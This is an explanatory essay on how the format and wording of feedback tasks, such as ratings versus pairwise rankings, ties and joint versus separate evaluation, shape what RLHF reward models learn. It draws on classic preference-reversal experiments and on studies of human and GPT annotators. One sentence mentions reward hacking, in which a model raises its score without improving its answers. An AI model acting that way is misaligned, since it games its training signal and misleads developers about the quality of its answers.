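# How the format and wording of feedback tasks shape what reward models learn

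## What a reward model learns from, and what would count as an artifact

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number intended to measure how good the answer is. Developers train it on judgments of AI answers, originally made by people, and then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, divides it into reward modeling, which turns human preference rankings into a numerical reward, and fine-tuning, which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others.

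Developers collect preferences because they could not write down a formula for a good answer. They ask people to compare answers rather than write them because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data* (2026), a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

Psychologists have known since the late 1960s that people's stated preferences can depend on how they are asked. A person may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. If judgments of AI answers work the same way, a reward model trained on them will reflect how the question was asked as well as what the people answering it prefer. Working out how much the question affects the model requires tracing a judgment through the system.

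### One judgment, from click to trained model

Suppose a user writes, "My brother wants to borrow money again. How do I say no?" A language model produces two answers. Answer A is three plain sentences. Answer B is longer and more sympathetic, and ends with a draft text message. An annotator, a person the developer pays to judge answers, sees both side by side and clicks a point mildly on B's side of a scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better".

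Most of the detail in that click is then lost. Anthropic used an eight-point scale of this sort in its early work, but Lambert notes that it still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training. A mild preference for B and an emphatic one therefore produce the same training pair, consisting of the prompt, a "chosen" answer (B) and a "rejected" answer (A). The pair doesn't record why the rater preferred B. "Chosen" also doesn't mean correct, since the rater only compared B with A, and both may be wrong.

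To get from pairs to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers B is then

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 2 yield the same prediction as scores of 103 and 102. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of judgments will favor the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts about 88%.

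Training works in the other direction, from observed clicks to scores. The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair the developer computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. If the untrained model happens to score A one point above B, it assigns the annotator's actual click a probability of only 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. Had it scored B one point above A, the loss would have been about 0.31. So training moves B up relative to A. Given enough judgments of the same two answers, the best-fitting gap is the one that reproduces the annotators' split. If 73 in 100 pick B, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If only 60 pick B, it is ln(60/40), or about 0.4. A change in the way of asking that shifts the split from 73 to 60 would thus cut the gap by more than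 half, and the formula has no term for the way of asking that could absorb the change.

Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores sympathy and ready-made text messages highly, the updated language model will produce more of both, including on prompts that no annotator saw. Developers may collect all their pairs beforehand or keep collecting them on the updated model's answers. If they keep collecting, any effect of the format recurs in each round.

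### Who does the judging in 2026

Language models now often do the annotator's job. Lambert's *Lecture 7* (2026) estimates that human preference data costs $1 to more than $10 per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. Lambert says AI feedback has become the default, although the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and no study has established the right balance between the two across all domains. Lambert also cites a rule of thumb from the early debates that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. It is doubtful that human data has little bias if the task format shifts people's judgments in a consistent direction.

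The other large development is rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong language model writes criteria for each prompt, with reference answers standing in for expert supervision, and an AI judge uses the criteria to estimate the reward. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, where the rubric has hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles (engaging language). Rubrics let developers train on tasks where no program can check the answer, but the format can still affect the reward because somebody has to decide on the criteria and the judge's instructions. *Rubrics Survey* (2026) lists bias in rubric-based evaluation among the open problems, along with reward hacking, in which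 a model raises its score without improving its answers.

### What the designer decides before anyone clicks

The elicitation format is everything about how the developer asks for a judgment, apart from the answers being judged. Lambert considers the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in it. An annotator can say which of two answers is better, or can score a single answer from 1 to 5. Developers sometimes convert one into the other. The UltraFeedback team paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly drawn lower-rated one, so a comparison in training data may come from judges who only gave ratings.

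The number of points on the rating scale and the option of a tie also change the data, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* (2026), which compares a five-point scale with a tie in the middle to an eight-point scale that forces a direction. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), give the usual coding of "no preference" as half a vote for each option, which pulls the two scores together. Without a tie option, an indifferent annotator has to pick an answer. If she picks at random, her choices average out to the same half and half. If she picks whichever answer is on the left, the developer can still cancel the effect by randomizing the display order. But if she picks the longer answer, randomizing the order doesn't help, and her choices become evidence that longer answers are better.

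Annotators also receive a question and guidelines, so they rarely judge answers only by their own idea of a good one. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (2026), D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth stress that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behavior. They compare RLHF to survey research for that reason, and to content moderation because the result determines which outputs a system permits. OpenAI released one of the few public sets of such instructions, for its 2022 model InstructGPT. It contains pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

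The designer also chooses who judges the answers. Paid professionals produce most of the data for the best-known models, and it is unclear whether their preferences match those of ordinary users. It is also unclear whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since people may favor replies that flatter them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues warn in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that time pressure encourages snap judgments. No one has thoroughly studied how small changes in an interface affect the people who use it, and Lambert calls designing these interfaces more of an art than a science.

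### The assumption that the asking does not matter

Treating all these formats as interchangeable means assuming what decision theorists call procedure invariance. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) defines this as the requirement that equivalent methods of elicitation yield the same order of preference. For example, someone who prefers A to B should also ask a higher price for A than for B.

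Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) compares measuring preferences to weighing objects. To find the heavier of two objects, you can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale, and both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options resembles using the pan balance, and rating or pricing them one at a time resembles using the sliding scale. The theory of rational choice requires that these methods also give the same order, and that equivalent descriptions of the options lead to the same preference (description invariance). Slovic notes that if either requirement fails, a person's preferences can't be represented as the maximization of a utility. If an annotator puts A first when choosing and B first when rating, for example, no pair of reward model scores fits both replies.

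Ghafouri and colleagues spell out three assumptions behind RLHF that papers seldom state: each annotator has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling many annotators recovers the true signal when they disagree. They accept that these assumptions may hold when one answer is plainly better than the other, because annotators then probably have stable preferences and the format may matter little. They doubt the assumptions for judgments about matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where annotators may be forming a view as they answer.

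Slovic's article opens with an old baseball story about three umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Applied to preferences, the third umpire's view is that people form a preference when they are asked for it. Slovic thinks the experiments on choice fit this view best.

### Four things a recorded judgment may be

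If the last umpire is even sometimes right, a click on answer B can reflect quite different states of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of recorded judgment, and the example of the brother who wants money illustrates all four.

The annotator may have no opinion on which refusal is better and click B because the form requires an answer. An answer from someone with no opinion is a **non-attitude**. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many answers to opinion polls were non-attitudes.

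Or she may form an opinion on the spot. If the previous item showed her a cold, curt reply, she is thinking about tone and picks B; after several rambling replies, she picks A. This is a **constructed preference**. It carries some information because she does care about both warmth and brevity, but the weight she gives each one varies.

An annotator may also have a clear opinion that the task fails to record. On the eight-point scale, 8 means the strongest preference for B, so an annotator who reads the scale backwards will record the opposite of what she thinks. The word "helpful" can cause a subtler problem. If one annotator takes it to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they are answering different questions. These are **failures of the instrument**. Achen made this case about political surveys in the 1975 article *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey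 Response*, attributing nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study to vague questions and response categories.

Finally, her preference for the short refusal may be a **stable value**, meaning it holds today and next month, when the question is reworded, and when she scores each answer by itself.

Ghafouri and colleagues admit that the categories blur together, particularly non-attitudes and constructed preferences. They distinguish these two by content. An annotator has nothing to form a preference about in a routine greeting, but she has several things to weigh in a neutral reply to a contested question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split gives a reward gap of zero whether the annotators are all guessing, all wavering, or firmly divided between A and B.

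Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is no great loss for constructed preferences, since someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a score that reflects it seems fair enough. They argue that the loss does matter where people had no preference to begin with, and where their choices vary with the order of display or the surface wording, which the reward model should not learn.

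As a working test, a preference counts as a "stable value" if it persists across time, equivalent wordings and response modes (choosing, rating, pricing and so on). An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass this test, though she is judging something other than what the developer asked about. A stable preference may also be mistaken. A person who has believed a medical myth for thirty years will favor the answer that repeats it, whatever the format of the task.

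How much such a mistake matters depends on why developers consult annotators. Coyne (2026) separates three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what the system should do. If the annotator's role is to provide evidence, the medical myth is an error. If she has authority, there is reason to count her stable preference even where the designers disagree with it, though hardly on whether a drug works.

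### Artifacts of the asking and artifacts of the learning

A pattern in a reward model's scores that reflects no stable value can have entered at two different points, and the remedies differ.

An elicitation artifact is a pattern in the judgments that comes from the elicitation format and would change with it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately tried to produce such patterns. They had people compare short drives by a vehicle on a grid, where each move cost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned fifty. These scoring rules stayed the same throughout. One can judge a drive by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions, and the two standards sometimes favor different drives. When the researchers changed only the question, stated preferences shifted toward the standard they were aiming for, although the effect was significant only for particular standards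 in particular settings. Training people in a standard beforehand brought their preferences into close agreement with it. The researchers present this as a useful way to get judgments that suit the algorithm, and they note that for single chatbot replies the standards they compared largely coincide. The experiment therefore shows that wording alone can change people's judgments, but the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

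A learning artifact is a pattern in the reward model's scores that is absent from, or weaker in, the judgments it was trained on. Suppose annotators pick the bulleted version 55% of the time when two answers differ only in their use of bullet points, which is a score gap of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the trained reward model scores bulleted answers a full point higher, which corresponds to a preference rate of 73%. The annotators' taste for bullets accounts for 0.2 of that point. The other 0.8 arose in training, perhaps because the better-informed answers in the data also tended to have bullets and the model did not separate the two features.

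Comparing the scores with the judgments reveals the 0.8 but doesn't explain the 0.2. People may like bullet points in general, or only when skimming two answers side by side, and the developer would have to collect new judgments in another format to find out. Either portion can grow once the language model starts optimizing for the score. More judgments of the same kind might shrink the learning artifact if they included enough well-informed answers without bullets. But more judgments in the same format would only make the reward model reproduce an elicitation artifact more exactly.

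## Gambles that people choose one way and price the other way

Psychologists found the first clear violations of procedure invariance in experiments with gambles. A few numbers describe a gamble completely, and economists already had an exact theory, expected utility theory, of how a rational person ranks them. In this theory, each gamble has a single value for a given person, which should determine both her choices and the prices she sets.

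### Good odds against big prizes

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reasoned that it should be possible to construct pairs of gambles where people choose one but put a higher price on the other. They had found in earlier work that people's choices between gambles, and their ratings of how attractive a gamble was, depended mainly on the probabilities, while the prices they named depended mainly on the money to be won or lost.

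In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94 per play. They called the bet with the good odds the P bet (for probability) and the one with the big prize the $ bet.

In the first experiment, 173 male students went through pairs like this, picked the bet they would rather play and marked how strongly they preferred it. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. They chose the P bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the P bet, later asking more for the $ bet in that pair. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse,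 so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. On average they asked $3.56 more than the expected value for a $ bet and 7 cents less for a P bet.

These bets were imaginary, and sellers tend to ask too much. So in a second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay to play each bet. In a third, 14 students received long individual instructions and then played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and set every price three times. Only the third round was binding, and they were reminded of their earlier answers before it.

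| Experiment | Chose the P bet, then priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet, then priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had chosen the bet named first. The rates of the two kinds of reversal were closer with buying prices, mostly because people stopped overpricing the $ bets. This makes expected utility theory harder to defend, because it allows some reversals with buying prices (paying for a bet changes what you can win from it) but none with selling prices.

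Careless answers, as Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled them, cannot explain the pattern. Their model assumes that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability p, the same in both tasks, and slips at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed proportions then determine the value of p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where slips would produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other, but the table shows that the two kinds were not equally common.

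Afterwards the experimenters tried to talk 11 of the 14 roulette players out of their reversals. Six gave way after a little persuasion. Three more changed an answer only when the experimenter explained how he could use their answers as a "money pump". He could sell a player the $ bet at her own price, swap it for the P bet she says she prefers, buy the P bet back at the lower price she set for it, and repeat. The other two refused to change any answers and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

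### Economists try to make it go away

The result also held for gamblers, not just students. Slovic describes a repetition of the experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents. In one pair of bets, gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet set a higher selling price on the $ bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott published experiments in 1979 that they said were meant to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections that would make the effect irrelevant to economic theory. For example, people might not try hard without real incentives, might name high selling prices out of a bargaining habit, or might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. To address these objections, Grether and Plott paid people according to their decisions, let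 them declare indifference, controlled for income and for the order of the tasks, tested for strategic pricing, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted. In 1982 another economist, Reilly, put the money on the desk in front of each participant and made the possible losses larger. This lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but a substantial number remained.

Experimenters have a standard defense against the bargaining objection. Studies of preference reversal usually compare a plain choice with a selling procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 (Collins and James, 2015). The seller names a price, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the seller receives the offer; otherwise she plays the bet. Her price therefore decides whether she sells but not how much she gets for the bet. If the bet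 is worth $4 to her and she asks for $6, she gains nothing by the higher price when the offer is $7 and misses a good sale when it is $5. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this to their roulette players, who practiced on up to a dozen trials and still reversed their preferences.

### Which answer is out of line

A reversal can happen because the person's preferences are circular or because her price doesn't match what she would actually accept. In their 1990 paper on the causes of reversal, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished the two explanations by adding a fixed sum of money to the experiment.

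Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3.80 and the $ bet at $6. The experimenters also have her choose between $5 in cash and each bet. If she takes the $5 over the $ bet, which she priced at $6, she has overpriced that bet. If she takes the P bet over the $5, she has underpriced the P bet. She may do both. But if she prefers the $ bet to $5, and $5 to the P bet, while still preferring the P bet to the $ bet, her choices are circular and the inconsistency doesn't come from her prices.

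People reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40% to 50%. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. "Overpricing" only means that the price is high relative to the choices. The experiment can't establish that the choices reveal what people really want and the prices don't.

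### Why the prize counts for more in a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic's first explanation was that people price a gamble by starting from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusting it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. One roulette player defended his price for a $ bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, though his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

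Slovic, Griffin and Tversky later generalized this into the compatibility hypothesis, which states that an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the response. They argued that this happens because converting a probability into dollars takes effort and introduces error, and because being asked for a dollar amount draws people's attention to the dollar amounts in the description.

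If compatibility explains the reversals, there should be fewer of them when the prizes aren't money. The researchers offered bets on prizes such as a week's pass to every movie theater in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Since some reversals remained, compatibility is probably not the whole explanation.

The hypothesis also implies that reversals can occur without risk. Tversky and his colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74% took the earlier payment, but when people stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75% put the higher value on the later one. More than half reversed. Schkade and Johnson had people uncover the probabilities and payoffs of gambles on a computer screen and recorded how long they looked at each. People who reversed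 spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who didn't reverse showed little difference.

*Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* later repeated the study of delayed payments and found reversals at similar levels, even after adjusting for imprecise answers. But it also found a good deal of circularity in the direct choices, along with overvaluation of both payments, and rejected the 1990 conclusion that pricing errors were the main cause.

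Imprecision in how people value gambles may matter more than the early papers suggested. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, timed people's choices and found that they took significantly longer over the ones they went on to reverse. The researchers conclude that reversals happen because people are unsure what each gamble is worth, and that one kind is much more common because of overpricing. This fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's calculation, which ruled out random error as the sole cause but not as a contributor.

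Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) propose instead that the attributes keep their values across tasks but people combine them by a different rule. They found that under some conditions attractiveness ratings fit the sum of a gamble's subjective probability and subjective payoff, whereas prices fit their product. This difference can reverse the order of two gambles. If one has a subjective probability of 0.9 and a subjective payoff of 0.25, and the other has 0.3 and 0.8, the first has the higher sum (1.15 to 1.10) but the second has the higher product (0.24 to 0.225).

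### Choosing by what matters most

Compatibility explains why people give money more weight when they price gambles. A separate line of research explained why choices might favor a different attribute. In 1975 Slovic had people adjust pairs of options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until the two were equally attractive. In a later session he asked the same people to choose between the options they had made equal. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, in this case the more accurate typist, although equally attractive options should be chosen about equally often.

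Tversky, Sattath and Slovic built a theory on this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). Their prominence hypothesis holds that people give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose than when they match. Matching means filling in a value that makes two options equal. In their best-known test, which compares two highway safety programs, Program X saves more lives and costs $55 million, while Program Y saves fewer lives but costs less per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked Program X.

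Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. For example, someone who fills in $40 million as the cost of Program X considers X at that price as good as Y, so she should choose Y when X costs $55 million. When the researchers translated everyone's answers into choices this way, only 4% were for Program X.

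The proposed reason is that the two tasks call for different kinds of thinking. A person can choose by asking which program does better on the most important outcome, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend to herself and others. To fill in the blank, she has to decide how many dollars a life is worth.

Most rating tasks use a format other than a simple choice or a blank to fill in. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared several types of response using options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when they chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one to the other. They favored it less often when they used rating scales, and least often when they matched values or gave amounts of money.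 Comparing two options on a scale of preference strength therefore produced answers that resembled choices rather than ratings.

Both mechanisms can act on the same pair of options. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues used them together to predict reversals between cleaner air and consumer goods. Clean air is the nobler cause, which gives people a good reason to choose it, while an upgraded computer readily brings a price to mind. Slovic reports that in one comparison, 41% of people chose cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer.

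### One dictionary or two

The classic gambling experiments changed both the task and how the bets were presented. People chose between two bets shown together, then priced each bet by itself. One roulette player told the experimenters that his assessment of the $ bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) separated the two changes by keeping the response the same. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary with between $10 and $50 to spend. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, but all of them stated the most they would pay for each dictionary they saw.

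Students who saw both dictionaries said they would pay more for B, which was bigger but had a torn cover. Among students who saw only one, those who saw A said they would pay more than those who saw B. This second difference was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was highly significant. Everyone stated a price, so compatibility between prices and dollars can't explain the change.

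Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the cover, while those who see both can compare 10,000 entries with 20,000 and take the difference into account.

This account, unlike prominence, predicts that if an attribute is hard to judge only because people don't know the range of values, telling them the range should make the reversal disappear. Hsee tested this with two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. A lower rating means cleaner sound. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with the cleaner sound, while students who saw only one would pay more for the one with the larger capacity. Other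 students, who were also told that ratings on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%, would pay more for the cleaner sound whether they saw one machine or both. Knowing the range doesn't make sound quality more important to people, so a difference in importance could not have caused the original reversal.

The effect can even lead people to value a set of goods less when it contains more. Hsee (1998) found that people who judged dinnerware sets separately valued a set of 24 intact pieces above one with the same 24, seven more intact pieces, and some broken ones. When people saw the two sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

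*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested the effects of both the response and seeing one bet at a time by having people choose or price gambles, either jointly or separately. People who evaluated the gambles separately preferred the high-variance ones, which resemble the $ bets, whether they were choosing or pricing. Joint evaluation moved preferences toward the safer gambles under both responses. Some of the effect that the early papers attributed to naming a price may therefore come from judging a bet without a comparison. That can't explain the whole effect, because Fischer and Hawkins got different answers from different responses when people saw options in pairs.

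### Are preferences made or found?

Slovic thinks people construct their preferences with whatever method the task suggests, such as adjusting from a starting number, relying on the most important attribute, or ignoring what the options have in common. He limits the claim to options that are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. It presumably doesn't apply to someone choosing the same coffee they have bought for ten years.

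If he is right, a better question won't uncover the true preference, because there may not be one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew this conclusion for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river. They wanted survey designers to see themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, and to help respondents build a defensible value by working through its components openly.

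Plott, by contrast, concluded that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, which he set out in 1996, people give impulsive and noisy answers when a task is unfamiliar, and their answers become coherent as they gain experience under real incentives. On this view, preference reversals would be mistakes that people make because they are new to the task.

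The evidence from markets is mixed. Knez and Smith let people trade the bets with one another and still observed reversals. So did Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, who ran the money pump on people whose answers were inconsistent. But Chu and Chu, and later Cox and Grether, eliminated the effect in markets that combined repetition and feedback with harsh penalties for inconsistency. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, used a second-price auction among other methods, where the winner trades at the next-best bid, so nobody gains by misstating a value. Reversals still appeared in the first round, as they do outside markets, which suggests that the auction's rules alone did not remove them and that people had to learn from playing it.

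It is less clear what traders in the market experiments learned. A trader who keeps losing money on $ bets has good reason to lower her prices whether or not she has discovered anything about her own tastes. To test whether people discover their preferences or construct them, researchers could train groups under different procedures. If people discover their preferences, the groups should converge on the same order of preference. If people construct them, each group could become perfectly consistent and still disagree with the others, because each had learned the habits that its own procedure rewarded. The market experiments mostly show that consistency can be taught, which is compatible with both views.

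They also show how much teaching people needed before their choices and prices became more consistent. A gambler learns what her bet paid and a trader learns how much money she lost by being inconsistent, but a person who judges writing seldom gets a comparable signal that her preference was wrong. Even if Plott is right about markets, there is little reason to expect people to discover their preferences by judging one text after another.

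### What this predicts for judging texts

None of these experiments used prose, and a paragraph doesn't come with its attributes listed in a table. The mechanisms still lead to fairly definite predictions about how people will judge texts.

A reader who scores one text at a time is likely to give too little weight to qualities that are hard to assess alone. Completeness is probably one of them. Someone reading a single explanation of a drug's side effects may not know that it leaves two out, but she will notice a spelling mistake or a brusque tone, which are comparable to the torn cover. If she then sees a second explanation that includes the two missing effects, the omission becomes obvious and should lower the first text's score more than those flaws do. The dinnerware result suggests a more specific test. Researchers could add several useful points and one clumsy paragraph to a good short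 answer. Readers who see only one version should tend to score the shorter one higher, while readers who see both should tend to prefer the longer one.

Comparison should favor the quality readers think most important or the one they can compare most easily, and these may differ. Most readers would probably say accuracy matters most in a factual answer, so the prominence effect implies that accuracy should count for more when they choose between answers than when they score them. But that only helps if they can tell which answer is accurate. When two answers give different dates for the same treaty, a reader who doesn't know the date can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which. She can immediately see which answer is longer or has more examples, and may choose on that basis.

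The CD changer experiment also suggests a way to reduce the gap between the two formats. Readers who score texts one at a time could first see a weak, a typical and an excellent answer to the same kind of question. These examples would help them judge completeness, as the range helped people judge distortion. If their scores then moved toward the order that other readers give when comparing texts, the original disagreement would have come from not knowing what a good answer looks like. If the scores did not change, the cause would more likely be the type of response readers were asked to give, as it was for the highway programs.

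## The same answers scored alone and compared in pairs

Hsee's students ranked two dictionaries one way when they saw both and the opposite way when each student saw only one. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for a similar effect in judgments of answers that Alpaca-7B, a small language model, had written to everyday instructions. In the rating format, a judge read one answer and scored it from 1 to 7. In the ranking format, a judge read two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. The guidelines for both formats were to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs both ways, and GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, judged about 42,000.

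To compare the formats, the researchers converted each pair of ratings into a preference. The higher-rated answer won, and equal ratings counted as a tie. Ratings and rankings disagreed on about 60% of pairs, whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the feedback.

### Most of the disagreement involves ties

Two verdicts can disagree because the formats produced opposite winners, or because one produced a winner and the other a tie. Only opposite winners amount to a preference reversal. Adding up the cells of the paper's cross-tabulation separates the two cases:

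| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

In about one in seven human comparisons, the answer that scored higher alone lost when the two answers were compared directly. Among pairs where both formats gave a winner, the winner changed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

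The number of ties depends on details of the form. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, so two answers often got the same number. The ranking form labeled its tie option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", and people produced fewer ties there (31%) than with ratings (41%). When ranking, GPT-3.5 had to choose one answer. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if its choice changed, which happened for 47% of pairs. Its ranking ties therefore reflect the effect of order, unlike its rating ties, which occur when two answers get the same number.

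It's unclear how much of the disagreement the format caused. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agree when the format stays the same. They compared one person's choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point whenever exactly one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between formats rises from 40.6% to 63.1%, no worse than agreement between people. Both figures are only modestly above the 56% or so that two unrelated sets of verdicts would score with the table's proportions of ties and winners. The format may still have reduced agreement, because the table pools three people's judgments in each format, and pooled verdicts ought to agree more often than one person agrees with three.

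The ratings and rankings also came from different annotators, thirteen for each, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the annotators as well as between the formats. The GPT-3.5 results are better evidence of the format's effect because the same model did both tasks. Even when GPT-3.5 chose the same answer in both orders and gave the two answers different ratings, it gave the higher rating to the answer it had rejected 38% of the time. GPT-4's overall mismatch rate was 50%, somewhat lower than GPT-3.5's overall rate.

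One of the paper's examples shows how a human reversal can happen. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, 15 to 30 words long, that named PersonX and PersonY once each. Both answers broke the rules. The first was short, had no blank and gave away the solution. The second, a story about two people sharing an orange, was far too long and repeated the names throughout. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the story, and one of them called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated each answer on its own gave the short one 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2. In their comments on the story, they mostly listed the rules it broke.

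Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite contrast in their abstract, with raters favoring dense answers and rankers favoring accurate ones. In this example, the raters judged the answers by whether they followed the instructions, while the rankers chose the livelier text. Slovic's observation that people ignore what two options have in common would explain the rankers' choice, since both answers had failed the task and that failure gave no reason to prefer either one.

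### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people score and compare answers. Thirty-three graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. Each student scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and compared the same answers in pairs at a different time and in a different order, with "none" as an option.

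Students gave the same verdict in both formats in 60% of cases. In another 28%, they picked a winner in one format and a tie in the other. In the remaining 12% or so, they reversed their preference, close to the 14% in the earlier study. Two different students using the same format reversed each other more often than one student did across formats, in 14% of cases when scoring and 19% when comparing.

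Dsouza and Kovatchev draw a stronger conclusion, that scoring and comparing may measure different things. Part of their evidence is that once they discard the ambiguous pairs, agreement is lower across formats than within a format (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.56 against 0.61 and 0.64). However, they defined a pair as ambiguous if the two students disagreed strongly about it within a format, so discarding those pairs almost automatically raises agreement within formats. In the full data, agreement is higher across formats (0.50) than within them (0.38 and 0.40). Their other evidence is that the pairs that split the students in one format were mostly not the ones that split them in the other. With only two students per pair, chance would produce much of this mismatch. To isolate the effect of the format, the students would also have had to do the same task twice.

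Scores and choices agree much more closely when people give both in one sitting. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, annotators saw two answers at once, rated each for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, and then said which they preferred and how strongly. After averaging over several annotators, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the stated preference at 0.90, compared with 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. Averaging explains some of the gap, and so does the wish to be consistent, since someone who has just given a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the 2. The annotators also saw both answers while rating them, so their ratings were already a kind of comparison.

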